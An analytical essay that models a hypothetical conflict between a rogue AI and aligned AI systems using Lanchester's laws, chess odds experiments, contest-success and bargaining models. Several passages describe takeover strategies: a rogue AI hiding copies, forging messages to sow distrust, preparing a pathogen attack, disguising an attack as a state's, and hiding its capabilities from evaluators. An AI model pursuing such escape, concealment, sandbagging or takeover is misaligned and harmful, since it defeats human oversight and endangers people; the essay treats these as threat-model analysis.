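*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND Corporation report, relies on the square law to examine whether AI favours quantity or quality. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes the report's main historical example. In 1945 Germany had the first operational jet fighter, the Me 262, which was roughly nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang, a propeller plane. Under the square law, three times as many Mustangs would have been enough to offset this. The RAND researchers suggest that nine to one is probably about the largest advantage in quality a side can have over a sophisticated opponent.

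They apply the same reasoning to robotic aircraft. One air force has 300 excellent autonomous jets, able to destroy nine enemies for every jet lost, and the other has 950 cheaper drones. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500. The drones win with about 300 left. The victory is narrow, since 900 drones would only have matched the jets, and it depends on the drones being able to concentrate their fire.

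ScienceBlog reports that a side relying on larger numbers once had to spend more overall to overcome better weapons, but that AI could make the larger force the cheaper one. A robotic aircraft doesn't need an ejection seat, life support or a trained pilot, and an air force can store it for years like a missile. RAND estimates that a Chinese J-20 fighter with a pilot would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic aircraft similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie, so 950 of the robotic aircraft would cost about as much as 202 J-20s.

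Burdette and colleagues conclude that the US military should look for ways to use AI that "leverage mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". Mission command means that senior leaders set objectives and local units decide how to achieve them. The emphasis on mass favors an aligned side with 99% of the compute, as long as it can turn that compute into fighting units. Under the square law, a rogue side whose units were nine times as effective would need a quarter of both sides' combined units to match the aligned side.

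There are two reasons not to read too much into this. The ceiling of nine to one comes from aircraft, and AI workers may differ in quality by much more, especially if one side has a far better model. The RAND team also recommends deception, which helps a side keep its opponent from concentrating fire, and describes "fog of war machines", AI systems that would coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements to confuse the enemy. According to ScienceBlog, combining data from many sensors is an NP-hard problem, one of a class for which more computing power doesn't guarantee a solution in time. Even a searcher with far more resources could therefore struggle to find someone who hides cleverly.

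### How well the laws fit real battles

The square law's most famous success is the battle of Iwo Jima in 1945, for which there are daily records of American strength over 36 days. Engel found in 1954 that the square law matched these records, and Samz confirmed this in 1972 using different records (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model*). Stymfal reanalysed the battle in 2022 and measured each law's fit with R², which is 1 when a model matches the data perfectly. The square law scored 0.9937 and the linear law 0.9027. A logarithmic law, in which a side's losses depend on its own size but not on the enemy's, scored 0.9414.

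These results are weak evidence that the square law describes how the losses happened. All three laws scored above 0.9, even though they make very different assumptions about how much numbers matter. An army's strength often declines fairly smoothly during a long battle, so many curves with adjustable coefficients will come close to it. The daily records also cover only the American side. The Japanese soldiers fought largely from tunnels and bunkers, while the square law assumes an open battlefield.

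Kursk, the 1943 tank battle between Germany and the Soviet Union, is a harder test because daily records exist for both sides over two weeks. The basic laws fit these records poorly. Turkes in 2000, and Lucas and Turkes in 2004, divided the battle into phases and weighted different kinds of forces differently, but this didn't improve the fit much. Each side's effectiveness seemed to change from day to day, perhaps because of terrain and tactics.

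Studies of the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45 disagreed about which law fitted best. Lucas and Turkes analysed the campaign together with Kursk and found that many versions of the equations fitted the data about equally well, and none fitted very well. This probably explains the disagreement. If they are right, these campaigns can't show whether strength grows with numbers or with their square.

Liang and colleagues offer an alternative based on the idea from physics that a system follows the path that minimises a quantity called action. They used each day's data from Iwo Jima and Kursk to predict the next day's strength, and report markedly better predictions than the square law's. In its simplest form, their method predicts that an army will lose about the same percentage tomorrow as it lost today. It doesn't use the enemy's numbers, which are central to Lanchester's laws. These results cast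 some doubt on the square law, although recent trends often predict the next day well even when they don't explain who eventually wins.

Part of the difficulty is a shortage of evidence. The Dupuy Institute, which studies the history of combat, describes a long-standing "base of sand" problem in military modelling, which is that people know very little from observation about how real combat works. *Aggregate Combat Modeling Using High-Resolution Simulation* (Das, Sati and Gupta, 2026) explains that modellers often take their coefficients from detailed simulations or field experiments because historical data are hard to get, and its own example is a simulated tank battle. Such coefficients can make two models consistent with each other, but they can't show that either matches a real war.

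Joshua Epstein, a prominent critic of the laws, also objects to their structure. Armies retreat when they are losing too many soldiers, and they give up ground to gain time, but the equations assume a fight to the death. The square law also ignores crowding, since it assumes that every additional soldier can join in the shooting, however small the target and however many are already firing at it. Epstein lists a dozen battles from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries in which the smaller force won. These battles don't refute the laws, since the smaller force may have been much more effective, but they are a reason not to predict results from numbers alone.

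### Ants

Biologists have applied the laws to animals that fight in large groups. In 1993 Franks and Partridge argued that different ant species have evolved to exploit different laws. Army ants usually outnumber their victims, and they attack each nest together as soon as they find it, which suits the square law. Slave-making ants raid nests where the defenders outnumber them. Many of these species release chemicals that disrupt the defence and break the battle into duels, where the raiders' individual strength counts for more.

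In 2005 Plowes and Adams tested whether ant battles follow the square law by measuring deaths among fire ants fighting at different numerical ratios. A group's fighting strength grew roughly in proportion to its size, as under the linear law, rather than to the square of its size. The study covers only one species, but it gives cleaner evidence than any battle between humans because the researchers could choose the numbers and repeat the fight.

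The slave-making ants suggest that an outnumbered AI could avoid open battle by hiding, forging messages so that aligned systems stop trusting one another, or attacking many places at once so that each defender has to fight alone. If a rogue side with 1% of the compute brought about linear conditions this way, it would need workers 99 times as effective as its opponent's, instead of 9,801 times. Even 99 times is a large advantage to need, so avoiding concentrated fire might help it survive longer without giving it much chance of winning a war of attrition.

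### Where a conflict between AI systems would differ

The square law assumes that there is always an enemy in view. Das and colleagues use a more general equation that allows for hidden targets. Suppose that each rogue unit is exposed to attack with probability p at any moment. The chance that at least one of R units is exposed is 1 − (1 − p)^R, so the rogue side's losses become

dR/dt = −aA[1 − (1 − p)^R]

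If p is 1, this is the same as the square law. If p is so small that there is rarely any target at all, the expression in brackets is close to pR, and the equation turns into the linear law. (When only one side is hidden, the situation is closer to guerrilla war, for which there is a separate model.)

The aligned side could quickly destroy most copies of a losing rogue AI and then spend a very long time looking for the rest. Suppose each copy is exposed 1% of the time. With 1,000 copies left, the aligned side almost always has a target. With ten left, it has one about 10% of the time, and with one left, only 1% of the time.

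Concentrating force may also be difficult. Das and colleagues mention Helmbold's modification of the equations, which accounts for the larger force's inefficiency when the two sides are very unequal, as they would be at 99 to 1. Some defensive work divides up well, such as searching different computers, but the AI workers may all have to wait for one company to hand over its logs or one government to let them into a data centre. If crowding and delay meant that strength grew with numbers to the power of 1.5 instead of 2, a 1% side would need workers about 985 times as effective to match the other side.

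Both of Lanchester's original laws also leave out reinforcements. A rogue AI that can break into more computers may replace its losses, while the aligned side can build more chips and move existing ones from ordinary business to defence. In a long conflict, how fast each side grows could matter more than its starting size. An aligned side that owns nearly all the chip factories should have an advantage, although turning a factory's output into a working data centre may take months, and copying an AI onto a hacked computer could be much quicker.

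Perhaps the largest difference is that a deleted AI, unlike a dead soldier, can return. Suppose each of 99,000 aligned workers deletes one rogue copy every 100 days. Together they delete 990 a day, nearly all of a 1,000-worker rogue force. That would be devastating in an ordinary war, but if the rogue side still controls the computers and has a backup, it may be able to restart every copy within minutes. Aligned systems can restart too, so neither side gains much by deleting copies. Each side instead has to take away what the other's copies need to run, such as chips, electricity and network connections.

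Chips are more like soldiers, because a destroyed one is gone until somebody makes a replacement. But a hijacked chip starts working for the other side, so a conflict over computers is partly attrition and partly infection. If the rogue side destroys a thousand of the aligned side's chips, the aligned side's lead shrinks by a thousand, but if it captures them, the lead shrinks by two thousand and the rogue side has more machines for its next attack.

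## The view that a very small rogue share can be enough

Under Lanchester's laws, one side wins by wearing the other down. A rogue AI with very little compute would be foolish to fight that way, but it might not have to. It could stay hidden, prepare one attack that nobody can stop, and launch it when it chooses. One reader of Christiano's essay on strategy stealing thinks a rogue group with even 0.25% of the world's resources would have a high chance of winning, because current technology strongly favours attackers.

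### Attacks with a fixed cost

Suppose an attack takes W years of expert work to prepare. A rogue AI runs n copies of itself, each doing the work of q experts, and can stay hidden for T years. To finish in time, it needs

n = W/(qT)

copies. If the attack takes 1,000 years of expert work, each copy does the work of 50 experts and the AI can hide for six months, then 40 copies are enough. In a world with ten million AI workers, that is 0.0004% of them. If the aligned side doubled its compute, the rogue AI would still need only 40 copies.

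The aligned side's compute therefore matters only if it makes the attack harder or exposes the rogue AI sooner. If W grew in proportion to the work defenders do, the ratio between the two sides would matter again. So the view holds only if at least one kind of attack takes little work however much defenders do. The formula also assumes that the copies can divide up the work, but some steps can't be sped up this way. Growing a pathogen in a laboratory, for example, takes a certain amount of time however many copies there are.

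Pathogens are the usual example of destruction that takes few resources. In *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety*, PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, makes the same comparison between viruses and vaccines as Chan and colleagues. The speculative ratings in *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025) give attackers a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in computer security, while the balance in physical defence depends on the circumstances.

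A rogue AI may need an advantage in only one domain. The same essay's "single domain theorem" says that if attackers can win in one domain, and winning there is enough for a takeover, good defences everywhere else won't help. This is true almost by definition, but it is harder to tell whether any domain meets the condition. A plague that killed half of humanity would do irreversible damage, but a rogue AI running on a few hidden computers would still face about four billion survivors.

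Some defences also need few resources. A comment on *The offense-defense balance rarely changes* gives the example of asymmetric encryption, which most people assumed was impossible until it was invented in the 1970s, and which greatly favours defenders. Online commerce depends on it. Future inventions could help either side, so the attacks that need the fewest resources today are an uncertain guide to a conflict between advanced AI systems.

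Seth Herd argues in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that if many people control advanced AI, the first to attack will probably win, because it can hide while its intelligence and weapons improve exponentially. His argument depends on whether a small foothold can grow faster than defenders remove it.

### Defenders who hold back

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that even powerful, good AGIs (artificial general intelligences) would often fail to stop bad ones that had escaped control. One reason is that attack can be easier than defence. Another is that humans may not trust the good AGIs enough to let them do what is necessary. Responsible people may also be reluctant to use AGIs aggressively, and the good AGIs may be short of resources.

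If an attack is unstoppable, the good AGIs will lose however much people trust them. But distrust could cause a defeat even where defence is easier, because most of the aligned side's compute would do nothing useful. Such distrust would often be reasonable, because a government may be unable to tell a good AGI from a bad one that is waiting for an opportunity, and would hesitate to let either rewrite the software that runs its power stations.

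The law could slow defenders further. According to *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an aligned AI acts for people or companies who have to obey the law. If it found a rogue copy on somebody's server, it might need the owner's permission to delete it, or it might have to leave the job to a police AI, and the rules could differ between countries. The rogue AI could spread to any server it managed to hack. Lawmakers could give defensive AI more freedom, but AI systems with wide powers to enter private computers would themselves be dangerous. Defenders also benefit from acting legally, since they can openly raise money, recruit people and work with the authorities.

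Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem. That leaves extreme measures, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, or relying on friendly AGIs that humans can't correct. People might also build an enormous defence system after an AGI had caused a catastrophe. Byrnes considers all of these unlikely to happen.

This argument may be too pessimistic about distrust and legal limits, because governments can change their minds and their laws quickly in an emergency. But they won't have time to do so if a rogue AI can win in a single day.

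### Judgements from two sets of exercises

The players in the Washington exercise thought they had lost because they expected the surviving AI to rebuild its power by hacking, by manipulating people, or in some way nobody had thought of. The game ended before that happened, so their verdict depended on how clever they imagined the AI to be.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe four exercises that RAND ran with current and former US officials and researchers. The players had to advise the president after a fictional cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. By then the agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. Many players said that the country lacked the means to respond, and that an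 effective response might be nearly impossible.

RAND's scenario is weak evidence about tiny footholds, because it gave the rogue agents a large one from the start. But it does show how uncertainty about who is behind an attack could help the attacker. Players who suspected China of the attack wanted to prepare for war, while those who suspected a rogue AI wanted to cooperate with China to lock down networks. They couldn't do both, so a rogue AI might gain a great deal by making its attack look like the work of a government.

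Players in RAND's exercises also doubted that the government could switch off large numbers of machines, and they wanted a way to switch off only the dangerous ones.

### Chess with missing pieces

Nobody can yet test how far intelligence can replace resources in a real conflict, but chess offers a small-scale test. In a game played at odds, the stronger player starts with fewer pieces and has to make up the difference with skill.

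In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal played against Stockfish, a chess engine far better than any human, with some of its pieces removed. Chess skill is measured in Elo points, and a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten times as much as their opponent. Stockfish was rated about 3,549 and titotal about 1,100, which gives titotal a chance of about one in 1.3 million in an equal game. With Stockfish's queen removed, titotal won about nine games in ten. With two bishops removed, the players were about even. With only a rook removed, titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win.

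The chess engine Stockfish is a poor test of what intelligence can do from a losing position, because it plays as if its opponent will find the best replies. A comment on the forum version of *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* points out that newer engines instead model their opponents as strong but imperfect humans. Some versions of Leela Chess Zero, another engine, work this way. According to a comment on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, their developers trained them against programs that imitate human players.

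These versions beat people who would easily beat Stockfish at the same odds. The table gives results from grandmaster Larry Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). The second column is the engine's share of the material on the board, counting a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1. In blitz, each player has a few minutes for the whole game, and in bullet even less. In the classical games in Jerusalem, each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move.

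| Engine's handicap | Engine's share of material | Human opponents | Result for the engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 48% | Hikaru Nakamura, blitz | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | 47% | Hikaru Nakamura, blitz | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | 47% | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, blitz | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | 47% | 17 players with an average rating of 2,166, classical | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
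| Queen, in return for a knight | 45% | Jeffery Xiong, blitz | Lost 14–20 |
| Queen | 43% | Hikaru Nakamura, bullet | Drew the match |

Several other grandmasters tried the queen-for-knight challenge, but only Xiong came out ahead. When the engine played without its queen and got nothing in return, a human needed a blitz rating of 2,767 on the website Lichess to break even if the engine had White, and 2,607 if it had Black, according to a survey that Kaufman describes in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*. These ratings are roughly the strength of an international master, the title below grandmaster.

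The engine did much worse when its human opponents had more time to think. At rook odds, it performed like a player rated 2,909 in blitz but only 2,321 in classical games, in which it kept playing at blitz speed while the humans thought for longer. If the same is true of real conflicts, a rogue AI that gives its opponents months to think loses much of its advantage over humans, but it loses less against aligned AI, which can think just as fast.

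The value of extra pieces also depends on who has them. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) estimates that each point of material is worth about 70 Elo points. But Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, says a knight is worth around 1,000 Elo points to an international master and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who is likely to lose a piece soon anyway. Similarly, an aligned side that can't organise its compute may gain little from having more of it.

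The engine's methods also resemble those of an outnumbered army. Equal exchanges favour the side with more pieces, so titotal traded as many as possible. If both sides lose all their bishops and knights in a queen-odds game, the human's lead grows from 30% to 50%. The odds engines avoid such trades and keep the position complicated until their opponent makes a mistake. In Jerusalem, nobody with an accuracy score below 97% beat the engine at rook odds.

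### How far the analogy goes

In all of these games the engine had at least 43% of the material, while a rogue AI might have 1% of the world's compute or less. Even a king and one pawn against a full set of pieces would be a larger share, at 2.5% of the material, and any competent player could beat that. The engine can lose even with a smaller handicap. When it started without its bishops and knights, it eventually lost to a commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played about 15 ordinary games of chess.

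Chess shows that a much more intelligent player can lose if it has too few resources. But it can't show how large a disadvantage intelligence could overcome in the real world, because both chess players see the whole board, know all the rules and take turns, and neither can recruit the other's pieces. titotal accepts that secrets, new technology and betrayal would favour the more intelligent side. A reader of the experiment added that a malevolent AI wouldn't announce itself when it was weakest, whereas a human playing chess always knows that the game has started.

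In other ways, chess favors the engine more than a real conflict would favor a rogue AI. An engine can win by trapping a single piece, the king, whereas humanity has no one leader or city whose loss would end the conflict. The humans also have to play without help. Leela Chess Zero's queen-for-knight challenge offered a $300 prize but excluded anyone suspected of using another engine. In a real conflict, the aligned side could use its best AI, and an extra queen would be decisive between two equally good engines.

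### What a rogue AI needs from people

An AI on a few hidden computers still depends on people for electricity and working hardware. People can destroy its computers if they find them, and titotal remarks that intelligence is little help against a missile flying towards a server farm. *Why misaligned AGI won't lead to mass killings* argues that an AI could never gather more physical power than the US military or most other militaries. But an AI wouldn't need that much power if it could release a pathogen or trick two armies into fighting each other.

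The AI researcher David Krueger distinguishes autonomous AI systems from those that are also self-sufficient. An autonomous AI can act without instructions, but it may still need people to keep it running. If it killed everyone, the power stations would soon stop, and so would the AI. To survive, it would first need robots that could maintain a power supply and eventually make new chips, or it would have to keep some people alive to work for it. Building that kind of industry in secret is much harder than hiding 40 copies of a program.

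A tiny rogue side's dependence on people is a good reason to doubt that it could eliminate humanity and carry on alone. This dependence is less reassuring about irreversible damage, because an AI that didn't care about its own survival, or that misjudged the consequences, could release a pathogen without planning for what came next. It would need people to do the laboratory work, but it might be able to hire them with stolen money.

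### When the rogue AI isn't the cleverest

The example of 40 copies assumed that each could do the work of 50 experts, but the first AI systems to go rogue may be much less capable. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes it as plausible that early threats will be no stronger than humanity. It quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that a model whose developers will replace it within months may have to rebel as soon as it has any chance of winning. These early attempts could fail and give people a warning.

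An early rogue AI might also find it hard to improve itself. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes one that decides against designing a more capable successor, because it would have to solve the alignment problem to make sure the successor shared its goals. *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems of human ability could still be dangerous in large numbers, but running that many requires a lot of compute, so the argument doesn't support the view that a tiny share is enough.

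If the aligned side has AI of similar ability, the rogue AI loses its advantage in intelligence. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) argues that if the world's strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings by then. The comparison is fair on engineering, but somebody has to decide before the attack to install the filters in millions of buildings with different owners.

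Even if the two sides are similarly capable, attacking can still take less compute than defending. If the aligned side has 99% of the compute and uses it as efficiently as the attacker, it can build defences that take up to 99 times as much compute as the attack. If it commits only a tenth of its compute, the limit falls to about ten times. In both cases, it couldn't stop a pathogen that took a thousand times as much compute to stop as to create, although a defence such as better ventilation could be built once and work against many attacks.

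### One success in many attempts

To win, a single small rogue AI has to get through four stages. It must escape with enough compute and stay hidden while it prepares, plan a decisive attack with only a few copies of itself, find a way to carry out the physical steps, and get past whatever defences people and their AI systems have built. If it had a 50% chance of passing each stage it reached, its overall chance of winning would be about 6%.

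However, there may be many rogue AIs. If each had a 6% chance of success, about 11 independent attempts would give a roughly even chance that at least one succeeds. If each had a 1% chance, it would take about 69 attempts. Someone can therefore expect nearly every small rogue AI to fail and still think a small share is very dangerous.

Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because defenders could learn from each failure and the weaker AI systems would probably try first. An early failure might lead governments to search for hidden copies and prepare for the next attack, so that later attempts were less likely to succeed even though the AI systems were more capable. But defenders can't learn from an attempt they never notice, such as when an AI escapes, runs out of stolen computing time and disappears.

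## The view that effort matters more than share: contest models and the paradox of power

When a conflict began, most aligned AI systems would be busy writing software, answering customers and doing research, and their owners would lose money by moving them to defence. A rogue AI would have fewer commitments. Economists study this kind of imbalance with models in which each side divides its resources between producing goods and fighting over them. In many of these models, the poorer side puts a larger fraction of its resources into fighting than the richer side does, and ends up with a larger share of the total than it started with.

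According to *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006), Trygve Haavelmo modelled the choice between producing and taking in 1954, but few economists followed until Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman took up the approach decades later.

### From effort to chances of winning

These models need a rule that turns fighting effort into results, which economists call a contest success function. The most common one comes from Gordon Tullock's work on lobbying. If the aligned side puts F1 units of resources into fighting and the rogue side puts in F2, the aligned side's chance of winning is

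p1 = F1^m / (F1^m + F2^m)

and the rogue side's chance, p2, is the remainder. A unit could be a chip, or anything else that a side can use for either work or fighting. The same formula can also describe how the sides divide a prize.

Economists call the exponent m decisiveness, because it sets how much an advantage in effort raises the odds of winning. If the aligned side puts in nine times as much effort as the rogue side, its odds of winning are 9 to 1 when m is 1 and 81 to 1 when m is 2. When m is low, luck plays a large part, and when m is 0, effort makes no difference. As m becomes very large, the side that puts in more effort is certain to win, which is also what Lanchester's attrition equations predict for equally effective forces.

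Nobody knows what m would be in a conflict between AI systems. In 2006, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of contest success functions for any kind of conflict. *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus* (Clarke and Sopher, 2017) mentions one later attempt to calibrate them from historical wars.

Tullock's formula is the ratio form, because only the ratio of the two efforts matters. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposes an alternative that depends on the difference between them:

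p1 = 1 / (1 + exp(k(F2 − F1)))

Here exp is the exponential function and k sets how much each unit of difference matters. Under the ratio form, 9 units against 1 gives the same result as 90 against 10. Under the difference form with k = 0.04, the smaller side has a 42% chance of winning in the first case and 4% in the second. So if both sides' compute grew tenfold, the smaller side's chances could fall sharply even though its share hadn't changed.

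The two forms also give different results for a side that doesn't fight at all. Under the ratio form, it loses everything to an opponent that makes any effort. Peace is then unstable, because if neither side is fighting, either can go from half the prize to all of it with almost no effort. Under the difference form, a side that doesn't fight keeps something. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, k is 0.04 and one side values the prize four times as highly as the other. The side that values it more puts in about 66 units of effort, and the other puts in none but still keeps 6.7% of the prize. Hirshleifer attributes this to the effort that even an unopposed victor needs to find and extract all the spoils.

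Hirshleifer expects the ratio form to suit an open battlefield with full information, and the difference form to suit conflicts with refuges, poor information and a tired or distracted victor. The second description fits a rogue AI hiding on scattered servers rather well. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) finds that the difference form leads to peace, submission, insurgency or war, depending on the circumstances.

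Stergios Skaperdas showed in 1996 that both formulas follow from a few basic assumptions, or axioms. More effort must help a side and hurt its opponent. Only the sides' efforts can matter, not their identities. The result between any two sides must not depend on what a third side holds. These assumptions lead to a general formula, f(F1) / (f(F1) + f(F2)), where f is an increasing function. This becomes Tullock's formula if only the ratio of the efforts matters, and Hirshleifer's if only the difference matters. The assumption about identities fails if defending is easier than attacking, but economists can allow for this by weighting the two sides' efforts differently.

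### Why the poorer side fights harder

Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, uses the ratio form to ask how much each side would choose to fight. In the simplest case, total output is just the sum of what the two sides produce. Suppose they have 100 units of resources between them, and each unit that isn't used for fighting produces one unit of output. Total output is then

Y = 100 − F1 − F2

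and the sides receive p1 × Y and p2 × Y.

If the aligned side moves one more unit from work to fighting, total output falls by one. The aligned side would have received only a fraction p1 of that unit, so p1 is what the move costs it. In return, its share of everything else goes up. Differentiating Tullock's formula shows that p1 rises by m × p1 × p2 / F1 per unit, so the gain is that amount times Y. The aligned side should keep moving resources until the gain equals the cost, which happens when

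F1 = m × p2 × Y

The same reasoning for the rogue side gives

F2 = m × p1 × Y

Both equations can hold only if the two sides put equal effort into fighting. If F1 were larger than F2, p1 would be larger than p2, but the equations would then require F1 to be smaller than F2. So each side gets half of the output, whatever it started with. With m = 1, a rogue side that started with 30 units and an aligned side that started with 70 would each put 25 into fighting and split the remaining 50 equally.

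This happens because all output goes into a common pool. A poor side loses no more than a rich one by moving a unit from work to fighting, and gains no less, so both want to fight with the same number of units. That number is a much larger fraction of the poorer side's resources. Hirshleifer calls this the paradox of power. In its strong form the two sides end up equal, and in its weak form the poorer side only narrows the gap.

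### A side with 1% of the resources

A rogue side with 1 unit can't fight with 25. Suppose it fights with everything it has, so that F2 = 1 and only the aligned side produces anything. Total output is then 99 − F1. With m = 1, the rogue side's share is 1 / (F1 + 1), and the aligned side's equation becomes

F1 = (99 − F1) / (F1 + 1)

Multiplying out gives F1² + 2F1 − 99 = 0, which factors into (F1 − 9)(F1 + 11) = 0. The aligned side therefore fights with 9 of its 99 units, leaving 90 units of output. The rogue side gets a tenth of that, or 9 units, and the aligned side gets 81.

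The rogue side has no reason to hold anything back, because its equation gives a preferred fighting effort of 0.9 × 90 = 81 units, far more than it has.

With m = 1, the same steps show that any rogue side starting with up to 25% of the resources has a final share equal to the square root of its initial share. A side with 4% ends up with 20%, and a side with 0.01% ends up with 1%.

Greater decisiveness shrinks this advantage quickly. With m = 2, the aligned side's equation becomes F1³ + 3F1 = 198, so F1 is about 5.7 and the rogue side's share is 1 / (5.7² + 1), or about 3%. The table gives the results for four values of m when the rogue side starts with 1 unit and uses all of it to fight.

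| Decisiveness | Units the aligned side uses to fight | Output left | Rogue side's share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1 | 9.0 | 90.0 | 10% |
| m = 2 | 5.7 | 93.3 | 3.0% |
| m = 3 | 4.1 | 94.9 | 1.4% |
| m = 4 | 3.3 | 95.7 | 0.9% |

The paradox disappears at an m of about 3.7, where the rogue side ends up with the same 1% it started with. Above that, the richer side increases its share while using even less of its compute.

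### What the aligned side is assumed to want

With m = 1, the aligned side could cut the rogue side's share from 10% to 2% by fighting with 49 units instead of 9. It doesn't, because it would lose more output than it saved. That choice makes sense for two tribes dividing a harvest, but if the 10% is a chance that a rogue AI permanently takes over the world, most people would give up far more than a tenth of their output to reduce it. The model is therefore better at describing how a government would respond to a minor threat than to one it believed could end human control.

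Assuming a common pool also exaggerates what a small side can win. Heley (2022) notes in *The Paradox of Power* that Hirshleifer's equations make all income available for either side to capture. A rogue AI might be able to steal money and computing time, but not most of the world's houses and crops. If only a tenth of all output could be captured, with m still 1, the aligned side would put about 2 units into fighting and the rogue side would end up with about 3% of all output instead of 10%.

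Garfinkel and Skaperdas show another consequence of the model, which is more worrying for humans when the two sides are closer in size. The side that is better at useful work fights less, because it gives up more output for each unit it diverts to fighting. Suppose each side has 50 units and m is 1, but aligned compute is four times as productive at useful work. The aligned side then fights with about 21 units and the rogue side with about 42, so the rogue side gets two-thirds of the output. Garfinkel and Skaperdas suggest that this effect helps explain why kings and knights lived so much better than the people whose work supported them.

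The strong form of the paradox also depends on the two sides' work simply adding up. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that the richer side is more likely to win if each side's work makes the other's more valuable, or if the sides dislike risk.

### Testing the paradox with people

In *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) tested the theory in 24 laboratory sessions with 279 people. Abbink describes the design in *Laboratory Experiments on Conflict*. Each player in a pair divided an endowment between production and fighting, and the ratio form determined how the pair shared what they produced. The 12 versions of the game varied how unequal the endowments were, whether m was 1 or 4, and whether players kept the same partner.

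The poorer players generally caught up in the cases where the theory predicted it, and not in the others. Players also fought more when m was high. On average they fought somewhat less than predicted, but their choices were much closer to the prediction than to the cooperative outcome, in which both sides fight as little as possible. Players who kept the same partner cooperated a little more.

The prediction was least accurate in the situation that most resembles a rogue side with 1% of compute. Where the theory predicted that the poorer players would spend everything on fighting, they generally kept something back. Abbink points out that any mistake there could only lower their spending on fighting, since they couldn't spend more than they had. An AI might be more single-minded than the student players, but this experiment can't show whether it would be.

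Abbink also reviews an experiment by Carter and Anderton in which only one player had anything to steal, and that player chose its defences first. In theory, the other player shouldn't attack if its weapons are weak, but should put everything into attack once they are moderately effective. More than half of all choices matched the theory exactly, and more than two-thirds did in the final rounds. If the same holds for AI, defences that a rogue system can see in advance might prevent an attack, but only while attacking is fairly hard.

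These experiments support the theory's account of incentives. They don't show that real conflicts have a low m, because the experimenters chose it.

### When the richer side can finish the job

The model assumes that the rogue side's unit of resources is safe. The two sides fight over what they produce, so the poorer side has its whole unit to fight with, however badly it does. But in a conflict over compute, the chips are also targets, and if the aligned side unplugs the rogue side's servers, the rogue side can't respond by fighting harder.

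The possibility of a final victory also changes how much effort is worthwhile. In the example with m = 1, the aligned side starts with 99 units and ends with 81, so it loses 18 units in each round. If a round lasts a year and the aligned side could remove the rogue side for good by using 60 units once, it would be better off within four years. Garfinkel and Skaperdas argue more generally that sides may prefer war to repeated settlements if they care enough about the future, because winning improves their position for a long time.

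If the rogue AI keeps hidden copies, however, the 60 units might buy only a few quiet years.

### Why the two sides might settle

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually some deal that both would prefer to fighting. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this standard argument to AI systems with roughly human-level power. Suppose a rogue side has a 10% chance of winning everything and war would destroy a fifth of what there is to win. Fighting would give the rogue side 8% of the original total on average, and the aligned side 72%. Any deal that gives the rogue side between 8% and 28% is better for both than war.

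Such a deal would still reward the rogue side for its ability to fight. If it started with 1% of compute, it would end up with at least eight times its proportional share. A deal also might not free the aligned side's compute for other work. In the model used by Garfinkel and Skaperdas, sides that expect to divide output according to their chances of winning arm exactly as much as sides that expect to fight, because their weapons determine the terms. In *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict* (Chang and Luo, 2017), guarding a settlement takes even more weapons than fighting does.

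Goldstein thinks humans and AI systems would be unusually bad at reaching deals, partly because they may disagree about who would win. Suppose the rogue side thinks it has a 40% chance of winning and refuses any deal that gives it less than 32% of what is at stake. If the aligned side thinks the rogue side's chance is only 5%, it will offer at most 24%, so no deal is possible. Such disagreements are likely because there has never been a war of this kind, and scores on AI tests don't translate into chances of victory. Humans may also refuse to believe that software could beat them.

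Mohseni adds that AI systems may have a reason to keep humans ignorant. If humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and an AI loses little by hiding its abilities, then every highly capable AI hides them, whether it is aligned or not. Evaluators would learn nothing from a weak performance, and even catching an AI hiding its abilities wouldn't show that it was misaligned.

A deal can also fail because the balance of power is changing. If humans expect an AI to become much stronger, they can't trust it to keep to today's terms, so they may prefer to attack while they can still win. The AI can foresee this and may strike first. Goldstein notes that some of the most obvious subjects for negotiation, such as whether an AI may improve itself or must accept an off switch, would themselves shift the balance. In Mohseni's version, humans may halt AI progress even when both sides would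 have gained from continuing, because the AI can't make a binding promise about how it will treat them later.

A war may be hard to limit even if neither side wants to escalate it. Human enemies can sometimes agree on limits without discussing them, such as stopping at a coastline or sparing cities, because both recognise the same boundaries. An AI might have no territory, cities or civilians, so Goldstein expects such limits to be harder to find.

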